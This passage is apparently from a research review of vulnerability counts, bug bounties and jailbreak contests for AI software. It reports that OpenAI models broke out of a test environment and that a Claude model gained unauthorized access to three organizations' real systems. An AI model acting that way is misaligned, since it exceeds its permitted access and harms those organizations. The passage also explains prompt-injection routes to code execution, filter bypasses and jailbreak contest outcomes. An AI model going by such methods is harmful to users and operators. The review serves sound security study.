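Ma and colleagues avoided the labeling problem by reconstructing attacks. They searched three public databases for all 230 open-source components on huntr's list and removed duplicates, which left 2,888 vulnerabilities. Five researchers then traced how an attacker's input reached the vulnerable operation. They judged 2,772 to be unrelated to language models, and the other 116 make up their dataset, LiLCVE. In 41 of these, the attack depends on something the model does. The other 75 are conventional flaws in software built around a model.

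A flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for running models, belongs with the 75. The library could run an attacker's code while loading a malicious model file, before the model produced any output. LangChain, a toolkit for building on language models, had a flaw that belongs with the 41. One of its components had the model turn math problems into code and then ran that code, so an attacker could run harmful code by asking the model for it.

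The model is involved in 41 flaws, which is 1.4% of the 2,888 on huntr's list but 35% of the 116 in LiLCVE. The smaller figure is of little use because huntr's list includes general machine learning and computing libraries. The larger one depends on the strict test Ma and colleagues used to decide which flaws were related to language models. Shifat and colleagues found 226 advisories in a little over a year on packages for running or coordinating such models, nearly twice as many as LiLCVE has from 2023 to 2025. If the test excluded too many conventional flaws, 35% is too high. But Ma and colleagues also left doubtful cases out of the 41, which would make the figure too low.

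The share is similar in the GitHub sample. After allowing for overlaps, about 29 of its 100 advisories have at least one of the three labels that most clearly involve the model (prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency). The two methods differ considerably, so the agreement is mildly reassuring, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about a third".

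The 41 flaws fall into five groups:

- In 20 cases, software ran code or an expression that the model had written.
- In seven, it ran a database query that the model had written.
- In another seven, the model chose a tool or supplied the details for an action that needed special privileges.
- In four, the software displayed the model's output unsafely.
- In three, it misread or misdirected the output while processing it.

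Four CWE entries for injection cover about two-thirds of the 41. These entries put a query written by a misled model in the same class as one that an attacker typed into a form, although the defenses differ. Ma and colleagues describe a repair in which an AI agent blocked dangerous keywords in the model's queries, which also blocked some harmless queries. The project's developers instead made the database refuse dangerous operations, regardless of who or what wrote the query.

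Twenty-one of the 41 flaws are rated critical. Ma and colleagues say this share is higher than among conventional flaws in similar software, but they give the gap as 15.5 percentage points in one place and 28.8 in another. A higher share is plausible, because most of the 41 let an attacker run code or database queries, and such flaws tend to receive high scores whether or not a model is involved.

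### Repeated mistakes and very large projects

A class can also have a high count because different developers made the same mistake. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, studied this in reusable software for training, running and connecting models. They gathered 597 records from advisories, vendors' write-ups and huntr, all published since January 2024, and reduced them to 251 vulnerabilities in 18 projects. They could tell how an attacker would trigger 232 of these.

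They grouped the 232 by weakness and by the job the vulnerable code did. The strongest patterns across projects were:

| Pattern | Flaws | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion in interfaces that serve models | 16 | 4 |
| Access control bypass | 13 | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

Of the four patterns, resource exhaustion accounts for the most flaws, but request forgery appears in the most projects. A developer choosing what to check in a new project might prefer the project count, because one careless team affects it less. The four patterns together account for only 21% of the 232 flaws, so none of them dominates. The counts are not totals for each class, since a deserialization flaw outside model loading would be in another group.

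Dong and colleagues also show how one repeated coding mistake can inflate a vulnerability count. In LlamaIndex, a toolkit that connects models to data, they found more than 17 variants of SQL injection across modules for different databases. If each variant had its own advisory, that project alone would have more SQL injection labels than the whole GitHub study, which has 11. Their search tool also biases the counts because it starts from a published flaw and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. As such tools spread, already well-documented classes of flaw will gain more entries.

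OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps, is an extreme case. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 OpenClaw advisories from the eleven weeks after January 31, 2026. That is more than the keyword search by Shifat and colleagues found across all of GitHub in a year. A repeat of Shifat and colleagues' study for 2026 that gave each advisory equal weight could mostly describe OpenClaw.

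Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the part of the system where the vulnerable operation occurs. The gateway that connects OpenClaw's components has 121 advisories, and the channels that receive messages have 119. OpenClaw has a separate connector for each of 15 messaging platforms, and a recurring mistake was trusting senders based on a name or similar detail that they could change.

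Only 11 advisories (2.3%) concern the context window, the text the model reads. This is a low estimate of the model's role, because an injected instruction that exploits a weak command filter might be counted under the filter. The ranking of the parts by number of advisories also changed quickly. The command filter ranked first in February (24.2% of the 190 advisories published by then) but third in April (16.4%). An organized audit produced the first 73 advisories, and the mix shifted as other researchers contributed.

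### Agents and their connections

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, counted OpenClaw's flaws by CWE. They started with 602 advisories up to mid-May and kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable code. The advisories carry 84 different CWE labels. Authorization bypass is the most common with 77, followed by path traversal with 31 and operating system command injection with 30. Together, authorization bypass and four related labels for access control and authentication account for 136, or 30% of the 446 advisories.

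None of those five entries is among the ten most frequent in the GitHub study. An agent that takes commands through chat has to check who is authorized to give them, while a library usually leaves that check to the application that uses it. Programming language may partly explain why unsafe deserialization is near the top of the GitHub list but not among OpenClaw's leading classes. OpenClaw is written mainly in JavaScript and TypeScript, whereas more than half of the GitHub advisories concern Python packages, and the pickle serialization format is specific to Python. A breakdown of AI vulnerabilities by class may therefore depend a good deal on which programming languages it covers.

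Zhang and colleagues also tested whether standard tools can find these familiar weaknesses. Two widely used code scanners flagged a relevant file for 21.7% and 13.8% of 217 later advisories. With rules written for agents, the figures rose to 66.8% and 75.1%. But 44 of the 50 warnings the researchers checked from the new rules on OpenClaw's current code were false alarms. Tools designed for an old CWE class can thus miss flaws of that class in an agent, because the vulnerable code looks different there.

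Advisories also leave out much of what goes wrong for users. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) draws on Reddit discussions and GitHub issues about OpenClaw, which describe problems such as unsafe settings and unexpected behavior. It links these reports to both CWE categories and agent-specific failures, because CWE alone did not describe them adequately.

The newest count covers MCP software. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched for CVEs up to February 2026 and found 119 records. They kept only 24 after checking, as most were irrelevant, often because "MCP" also stands for things in chip packaging, industrial control and other fields. Command injection accounts for seven of the 24, path traversal for five and remote code execution for four. In 18, the software failed to check its input properly. With so few cases, two more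 path traversal flaws would have made that category as common as command injection. The records also don't show a trend over time. He and colleagues date 14 of them to January 2025, many only because the source gave a year and no month.

Three of the 24 are in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. The server passed some requests to Git without cleaning them, so an attacker who controlled the connected program could run commands. Someone without that control could plant text that led the model to make the same request. Because the flaw can be exploited without a model, it would probably count as conventional under the strict test that Ma and colleagues use. Many other flaws labeled "conventional" in LiLCVE may also be exploitable through prompt injection.

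The studies agree on some classes and differ on others:

| Study | What it counted | Leading classes | Flaws that involve the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayala and Garcia | Huntr reports on AI projects | Path traversal, access control | Not given |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 GitHub advisories | Command injection, code injection, deserialization | About 29% of the sample |
| Ma and colleagues | 116 flaws in language model software | Code and query injection, where the model is involved | 35% |
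| Dong and colleagues | 251 flaws in 18 projects | Resource exhaustion, access control, request forgery | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | 446 OpenClaw advisories | Authorization bypass, path traversal | Not given |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | 470 OpenClaw advisories | Sorted by component, not class | At least 2.3% |
| He and colleagues | 24 MCP flaws | Command injection, path traversal | Not given |

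Path traversal and some form of command injection rank high in most of the counts by CWE, across several kinds of software and two main programming languages. The studies are not independent, since several use the same databases and two cover the same project. Most of the data also predate the surge in automated searches for vulnerabilities. *SoK* (2026) reports that severe bugs at least a decade old surfaced several times more often in 2026, so the mix of weaknesses may already have changed.

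### From open-source packages to hosted products

The advisories contain little direct information about ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which run on their makers' servers. Huntr excluded attacks shown only on hosted versions, and OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its servers. Applying the open-source results to hosted products requires judging, for each class of weakness, whether the same code and the same opportunity for an attacker are likely to exist there.

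Commercial AI products share some code with open-source software. For example, a company may run its models with an open-source engine such as vLLM, which has had deserialization flaws. The company's product is vulnerable if it uses an affected version and an attacker can reach the faulty function. A chatbot's users normally can't choose which model file the server loads, so they may be unable to exploit a flaw in loading files. But a cloud service that runs models uploaded by its customers regularly loads untrusted files, so the open-source figures on deserialization are a reasonable indication of its risk.

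People who install an open-source package also take on security work that a hosting company does for its customers, such as requiring a login. In the GitHub sample, missing authentication was one of the weaknesses most often paired with the supply chain label. If someone puts such a package on the internet without a login page, anyone can reach it, while a commercial chatbot usually has an account system in front of it. Keeping customers separate is a typical problem for hosted products, as with the package service that ChatGPT's containers shared, but not for a program that one person runs on a laptop.

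The ways a model passes an attack along probably carry over best to hosted products. A hosted assistant that runs code or queries written by its model can fail just as LangChain did, and the ChatGPT and Copilot cases follow the same route from planted text to an unchecked action. Open-source advisories are a weaker guide to how often this happens in hosted products, because they tend to cover mistakes in code that a new version can remove, while researchers' write-ups about hosted products tend to cover novel injections. The share of hosted flaws that involve the model could be well above the roughly one-third found in open-source software, but the public record offers no good way to check.

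Agents and coding tools that customers install resemble OpenClaw more closely, even when a company sells them. Like OpenClaw, they run with the user's own privileges, read files from strangers and rely on a filter or an approval prompt to stop dangerous commands. Attackers could bypass OpenClaw's command filter by writing a forbidden command in a form it didn't recognize, and Cursor's file protection failed in much the same way. For these products, OpenClaw's advisories are probably a better guide to where flaws will turn up than a count of flaws in Python libraries.

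## What ordinary bounties leave out

Bounty reports and advisories mostly concern failures that break a security policy, but people also complain about AI products that give false or offensive answers. Piao and colleagues compared bounty rules with a database of AI incidents and the AI papers from four major security conferences.

### Incidents and research papers

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and failures involving AI, submitted by journalists, users and researchers. Piao and colleagues searched its 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 for those involving vendors in their sample. They found 320 incidents at 47 vendors (319 in one part of the study) and sorted them by type of risk. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of them and misinformation 15%. Together, these content safety problems account for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports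 of them.

The gap is real, but the two percentages exaggerate it because they have different bases. Five percent of 264 vendors is about 13, or roughly a quarter of the 48 vendors whose policies mention AI vulnerabilities. Among policies that address harmful or insecure output, ten accept it and 12 exclude it. But the incidents are concentrated at large companies, some of which refuse reports of such output. OpenAI accounts for about a fifth of all company mentions in the incidents and 26% of those in misinformation cases, and its policy at the time called such issues strictly out of scope. The study also reports 47% for toxic content and false information alone, which is hard to reconcile with 41% for the broader categories that contain them.

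Fewer incidents resemble what bounties pay for. Piao and colleagues match 29% of the incidents to technical flaws listed in vendors' policies, but that share includes cases where no attacker was involved and the system wasn't capable or robust enough. Privacy breaches account for 11%.

About a quarter of the research papers from 2020 to 2024 concerned attacks that copy a model or reconstruct its training data, but model theft and inputs crafted to fool a model accounted for less than 10% of the incidents. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016. Google and Microsoft were the first vendors in the sample to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, in 2023. The kinds of flaw that vendors' rules cover are therefore closer to the research than to the incidents, even though the rules came years after the research.

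The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it is not good evidence that vendors and academics are worrying about the wrong flaws. Journalists easily notice misinformation because the people who spread it want attention. A company whose model someone has copied may never find out, and if it does, it has little reason to tell a newspaper. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that vendors may quietly fix technical flaws.

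Bounties also affect what ends up in the incident database, because they are meant to remove flaws before anyone is harmed. Suppose AI products would cause 100 email thefts and 100 toxic answers a year without bounties, and bounty hunters prevent 90 of the thefts. Toxic answers would then make up 91% of incidents instead of 50%.

The papers are no better as a measure of danger. Researchers tend to choose problems they can study on their own computers and reviewers will find new. Work on discrimination or psychological harm often appears outside security conferences, so the sample would contain little of it however serious those harms were. An incident can show that a failure happens, and a paper can show that an attack is possible, but neither collection gives a rate that could be used to check the other or the bounty figures.

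### Contests for universal jailbreaks

Most bounty rules exclude jailbreaks, but Anthropic and OpenAI have run separate contests for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to comply with many different forbidden requests. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a trick that works once, because a person planning an attack may need help with several steps.

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the first of these contests in the summer of 2024. Researchers attacked a prototype of the company's constitutional classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block content forbidden by a written set of rules. To win, a contestant had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying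 over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the result is weak evidence about how well a defense practical enough for customers would work.

In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and let anyone try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four contestants did after that. Anthropic judged one contestant's method universal and another's borderline. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

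A later, invitation-only contest offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. An update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) reports that the contest had ended and that participants would move to a new one for Claude Opus 4, but it gives no results.

OpenAI's contests have concerned biology. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, starting from a new chat. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes and added that the prompt must not set off moderation. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI turned it into an ongoing private program and doubled the prize. Getting five answers with a single prompt is easier than getting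 ten, so a win in 2026 wouldn't show that GPT-5.5 was easier to break than GPT-5.

Anthropic tested safeguards against cyberattacks for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports the results of a public and a private bounty from the document that accompanied the model.

| Contest | Who could take part | Target | Top prize | Published result |
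|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Invited researchers | Ten questions | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Anyone | Eight questions | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited researchers | Unreleased classifiers | $25,000 | None in the closing notice |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Vetted researchers | Ten questions | $25,000 | None in the announcement |
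| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | Vetted researchers | Ten questions | $25,000 | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Vetted researchers | Five questions | $25,000 | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, ongoing since July 2026 | Accepted applicants | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, public, 2026 | Public | Cyberattack tasks | Not given | Two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one in about 1,000 hours |
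| Anthropic, Fable 5, private, 2026 | Private | Cyberattack tasks | Not given | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |

### What a contest measures

A contest shows whether people can break a particular defense with a certain amount of paid effort. It doesn't show how often customers jailbreak a model or how much harm they do with the answers. The 3,700 hours spent on the February contest, about two years of full-time work for one person, are also a lot for a bounty but little for a government that wants a weapon.

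Anthropic points out that some features of the February contest made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told contestants right away whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week instead of responding to what people tried. But a real attacker may need only one of the eight answers. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question and four passing the last, so far more people got at least one forbidden answer than found a universal jailbreak, which only one person did. Anthropic also reports 339 participants in total, which suggests that it left out people who passed nothing.

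Anthropic publishes hours as well as successes, so readers can check how much a difference between two contests means. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, once every 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour contest would find none 44% of the time. Two equally strong defenses could therefore have produced the 2024 result of no successes and the 2025 result of one. At the same rate, the 1,000 hours spent on Fable 5 would turn up none 76% of the time. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability in 1,700 hours of testing on a later system. A test of that length would find no universal jailbreak 63% of the time at the same rate.

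The calculation treats all hours as equal, but they aren't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, its method also worked for malicious tasks with several steps, though not for complete long ones. The public bounty had produced two jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, both on simpler tasks. According to SC Media, the institute warned against using its testing time to compare safeguards, and the bounty hunters may have attacked an earlier version. Still, who does the testing may matter more than how long they spend on it.

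Better evidence of progress comes from trying the same attacks on several models. 0DIN, a bounty program that pays for jailbreaks, tests each new model against its collection of known ones. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN has a commercial interest in the results because it sells testing tools. It also had to stop early when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, so the true number for that model could be higher. Developers can also train a model to resist known attacks, which would improve its score on this test more than its resistance to new ones. The drop is still large, and it doesn't depend on how many people entered a contest.

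### One model, several counts

Fable 5 also shows how much the number of jailbreaks depends on the definition. In June 2026, its count was zero for universal jailbreaks, two for narrow ones in the public bounty, and 11 for known jailbreaks in 0DIN's collection.

Anthropic suspended the model that month because of a US government order. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards outside any of these contests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes their finding as minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. As a precaution, Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and a jailbreak that reaches only those doesn't expose the behavior the company most wants to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak exposes some of that behavior, and a universal one exposes a whole class of it.

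In a separate dispute, a researcher published examples that Anthropic did not accept as a real failure of its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. A company that decides both what its safeguards must prevent and whether an answer is dangerous has considerable control over how many failures it counts. It also has information that outsiders lack, such as which model produced an answer.

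A shared standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks would help. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and published a draft severity scale. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

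Rating a jailbreak's severity relative to what rival tools can do is sensible for deciding what to fix first. But it means the number of jailbreaks rated severe could fall because rival tools improved, even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same. Anthropic's program also rejects methods of revealing Claude's system prompt, which Anthropic already publishes.

### Results under confidentiality terms

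OpenAI's biology contests should be informative because the company chooses people with relevant experience and pays well. However, contestants must sign an agreement that keeps all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential, so those who tried to break GPT-5 can't say whether they succeeded or how long they spent. OpenAI didn't say in its July 2026 announcement whether anyone had won an earlier prize. It may have doubled the reward because nobody had won, or because it had become more worried about biological misuse.

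Keeping the prompts secret makes sense because a working one could help someone make a weapon. Publishing the number of contestants, the hours they spent and the number of successes carries much less risk, and Anthropic published all three for February 2025. Secrecy about methods may also do harm. If a jailbreak also works on a rival's model, a contestant who has signed the agreement can't warn the rival without OpenAI's permission.

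### Private and internal findings

Piao and colleagues found ten vendors with private programs whose scope only invited researchers can see. Companies don't have to publish the rules or findings of such programs, and they may well send their best researchers there.

Companies also find flaws themselves, increasingly with their own models. OpenAI describes a recent security sprint in which more than 250 people used its latest models to search over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. In the year to March 2026, OpenAI rewarded outsiders for about 17 flaws a month. The comparison is rough because staff had also gathered existing findings, possibly including outsiders' reports, into a common list, so some of the 53 may have been old.

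OpenAI reports that its agents identified 37% of the sprint's findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software. The company doesn't give the total number of findings or divide them by class, so readers can't work out how many flaws there were or whether any involved prompt injection.

Internal and outside findings may soon be harder to tell apart. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI plans another AI-powered sprint, this time with outside researchers. If OpenAI's model finds a flaw while an outsider directs it, the company could count the flaw as its own discovery, a bounty report, or both.

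The 96 vendors at the other extreme have no reporting channel. About a quarter of them publish some information about their security, and Piao and colleagues suggest that they may rely on their own researchers or hired testers. Some sell data science platforms, which outsiders may find hard to reach, but a researcher who does find a flaw in one may have nobody to tell. Even a vendor with a channel may run its application on another company's model without disclosing it, so a researcher may not know which company can fix the problem.

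### Flaws that outsiders can't easily test

Some gaps have causes other than vendors' rules. Academics have studied data poisoning, or tampering with training data, extensively, and six of the seven policies that mention it accept reports. But testing it on a commercial model from outside is slow and risky. A researcher would have to get altered material into the company's training data, wait for a new model, and show that the material had caused its behavior. If the test worked, it could affect everyone who used the model, and some vendors forbid anything that might harm their AI systems. An academic can avoid these problems by poisoning a small model of their own.

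Bounties will therefore probably produce few reports of data poisoning, whatever reward a company could realistically offer. A company could make testing easier by giving researchers a small copy of its training process to tamper with. The results would show whether its filters catch altered data, but not how often real attackers have already got past them.

### What a count of zero can mean

When a program records no cases of a weakness, the count alone doesn't show whether the product lacks the weakness, nobody looked for it properly, or the rules kept reports of it out.

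Exclusions written into a program's rules are the easiest to check. Tripadvisor, a travel company, makes attacks on its AI systems ineligible for its bounty, so a lack of reports about them would be no evidence of how secure those systems are. Misinformation is absent from the GitHub advisories for a similar reason.

Anthropic provided an example of the second kind in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Before the review, Anthropic would have counted no such incidents, though all three had already happened. Bounty hunters could hardly have found them, because they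 can't see the company's test records.

Showing that a weakness is truly absent is much harder. Sometimes a product's design rules one out. For example, an attacker can't plant an instruction in an assistant's memory if the assistant keeps nothing between chats. But a bounty count alone isn't enough. At the end of the fifth day of Anthropic's February contest, the count of universal jailbreaks was zero, but the defense turned out to be vulnerable to at least one. Even the 3,000 hours without a success in 2024 are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of up to about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of similar effort. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak after a longer search, lasting thousands of hours, but still thought it likely that someone would eventually find one.

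The public data don't show which of these meanings applies to data poisoning. Microsoft's bounty listed model manipulation, which would naturally include poisoning, until September 2025. Microsoft hasn't published a count of valid reports in this category from before or after that change. If it received none before the change, its models may have been sound, or the tests may have been too difficult for outsiders. If it has received none since, the category's removal is another possible reason. A count would be useful only if a company published it with the rules that applied and some measure of how hard people had looked.

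## Using disclosure data to rank risks

Companies rarely publish counts with that much context, but developers still want to know what to fix first, so people who rank weaknesses use the counts they have. Their lists differ in what they count and in how far experts can overrule the data.

### The CWE Top 25

MITRE, the nonprofit organization that maintains the CWE catalog, ranks weaknesses almost entirely from public records. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula:

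score = normalized frequency × normalized average severity × 100.

Frequency is the number of CVE records that carry a weakness's label. To normalize it, MITRE subtracts the smallest count for any weakness and divides by the gap between the largest and smallest counts, so the most common weakness gets 1 and the rarest gets 0. Severity is the average score of those records on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, and MITRE normalizes it in a similar way. The two normalized values are then multiplied together and by 100. If counts run from 1 to 1,001 and severity scores from 2 to 10, a weakness with 501 records and an average severity of 8 scores 0.5 × 0.75 × 100, or 37.5.

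The 2025 list covers 39,080 records from June 2024 to June 2025, and much of the work went into correcting labels. MITRE picked out 9,468 records whose labels looked vague or wrong and asked the 281 organizations that published them to check. It heard back about 2,459 of them. One organization had often given a flaw both a specific label and the broader label above it. This raised the counts of the broader weaknesses, so MITRE removed the extra labels.

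In earlier years MITRE also converted every label to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, but it stopped in 2025. MITRE (2025) reports that CWE-269, improper privilege management, had 219 records under the new method and would have had 633 if MITRE had still relabeled narrower weaknesses as CWE-269.

MITRE accepts that rarely discovered weaknesses will score low, reasoning that the list shouldn't highlight mistakes developers aren't making. But a weakness can also score low because few people look for it or because programs reject reports of it, and the formula can't separate these cases.

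Frequency also affects the rankings more than the formula suggests. In *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020) applied an earlier version of the formula to 17,308 CVEs from 2019. At every possible length, the formula's list differed from a list ranked by frequency alone by at most three entries. The formula's top 20 were exactly the 20 most frequent weaknesses and included only one of the ten most severe.

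This happens because a few weaknesses have far larger counts than the rest, which leaves most normalized frequencies close to zero. Multiplying such small numbers by a severity of 0.5 or 0.9 makes little difference to the order. Galhardo and colleagues suggest taking the logarithm of each count twice, to shrink the gaps between common weaknesses, and rescaling the average severities to span the whole range from 0 to 1. MITRE's 2025 formula still multiplies the normalized values without these changes, so the criticism probably holds.

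### OWASP's list for web applications

OWASP's best-known list covers web applications in general. For the latest edition, OWASP (2025) asked contributors, including Bugcrowd, how many applications they had tested each year and how many had at least one instance of each weakness, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. OWASP counts this way partly because automated tools list every instance of a flaw, whereas human testers tend to list it once.

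The same method would make some of the unusual numbers in AI advisories less extreme, because OpenClaw would count as one affected application despite its hundreds of advisories.

OWASP's data cover more than 2.8 million applications. For each weakness, OWASP combines the share of applications affected with average scores for how easily attackers can exploit it and how much damage results. The scores come from about 175,000 CVE records. OWASP chooses eight of the ten categories this way and uses a survey of practitioners to choose the other two. It explains that a new test can take years to reach the tools that produce most of the data, and that some risks may never be testable at scale.

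The result is quite different from a ranking by count. Injection has more CVEs than any other category but ranks fifth. Software supply chain failures rank third despite having the fewest occurrences in the data, because survey respondents overwhelmingly voted for them and their average exploit and impact scores are the highest. OWASP says the count is low because these failures are hard to test for, which may be right but can't be confirmed from the data.

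### The 2026 list for language model applications

In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) describes as based on thousands of real-world incidents. The two earlier editions relied on expert judgment. For the new one, according to ReversingLabs, a security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to automated classifiers, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. A vote by practitioners still makes up three-quarters of the ranking's weight and the incidents one-quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

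Disclosure data therefore influenced the list only modestly. The sources were public databases, so a bounty report that never led to a public record would not have affected it.

The table compares the new ranks listed in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) with the labels in the GitHub sample that Shifat and colleagues studied.

| Category | 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Labels in 100 GitHub advisories |
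|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 | 44 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 | 12 |

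Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says that security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach a public database. This is possible, but the same could be said of any category with a low count. The explanation needs some evidence that defenses against injection work better than defenses against other risks. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. If he is right, any success in stopping injections must come from the controls around the models.

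The low count of prompt injections may partly reflect how incidents were recorded and classified. Prompt injection was the third most common category in the GitHub sample, where an advisory could have several labels. A classifier that assigned only one category per incident, or relied on descriptions that omit the prompt, would find fewer cases.

OWASP must have combined something more detailed than ranks, such as scores in which prompt injection had a large lead among voters, because a weighted average of ranks could not have kept prompt injection first. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so its average would be at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the vote and the data fully agree, would come out ahead with an average of 2 if both ranked it second.

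Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. None of the 100 GitHub advisories concerns it, so the database of AI harms probably supplied most of the cases. A category's rank in the incident data can therefore depend on which databases are included and in what proportions.

### A worked example

The GitHub sample is small enough to show how much a ranking depends on such decisions. The example below applies the CWE formula to the OWASP categories. Shifat and colleagues report severity by programming ecosystem, not by category, so **the average severities here are invented**, as is the 2-to-10 range assumed for individual scores. The example leaves out misinformation and system prompt leakage because they have no advisories and therefore no average severity. The remaining categories have between 1 and 44 advisories each.

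| Category | Labels | Invented average severity | Assumed acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | 7.6 | 90% |
| Excessive agency | 20 | 8.8 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 18 | 8.4 | 70% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | 6.8 | 100% |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | 6.0 | 50% |
| Improper output handling | 12 | 8.4 | 45% |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | 8.0 | 85% |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | 5.2 | 100% |

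For prompt injection, the normalized frequency is (18 − 1) ÷ (44 − 1), or 0.395. The normalized severity is (8.4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.8. Multiplying the two together and then by 100 gives a score of 31.6.

The next calculation removes supply chain labels that only record where a flaw is. Doing this properly would require rereading all 44 advisories. As an approximation, the example keeps five labels and removes the other 39. The five are for supply chain advisories in which Shifat and colleagues found unsafe deserialization, which an attacker can often exploit by supplying a malicious model file.

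The example then divides each remaining count by an acceptance rate, to estimate how many flaws people would have reported and published if every program accepted every class. Most of the rates are rounded from Piao and colleagues' counts of AI vendors' policies, and some of their classes match OWASP's only loosely. For excessive agency and supply chain, the example uses the rate for classes named after a violated security goal. The rates for unbounded consumption and vector weaknesses are guesses. Open-source maintainers may also accept different classes than AI vendors do.

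The final calculation again covers all 44 supply chain labels, using the double logarithm and the method of normalizing severity that Galhardo and colleagues proposed. Each cell shows the rank, then the score.

| Category | CWE formula | Most supply chain labels removed | Then divided by acceptance rate | Double logarithm, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 1 (70.0) | 7 (14.7) | 7 (9.7) | 3 (66.7) |
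| Excessive agency | 2 (37.6) | 1 (85.0) | 3 (54.7) | 1 (82.4) |
| Prompt injection | 3 (31.6) | 2 (71.6) | 2 (59.9) | 2 (70.9) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 (22.3) | 3 (50.5) | 5 (29.1) | 6 (34.8) |
| Improper output handling | 5 (20.5) | 4 (46.3) | 1 (62.2) | 4 (60.8) |
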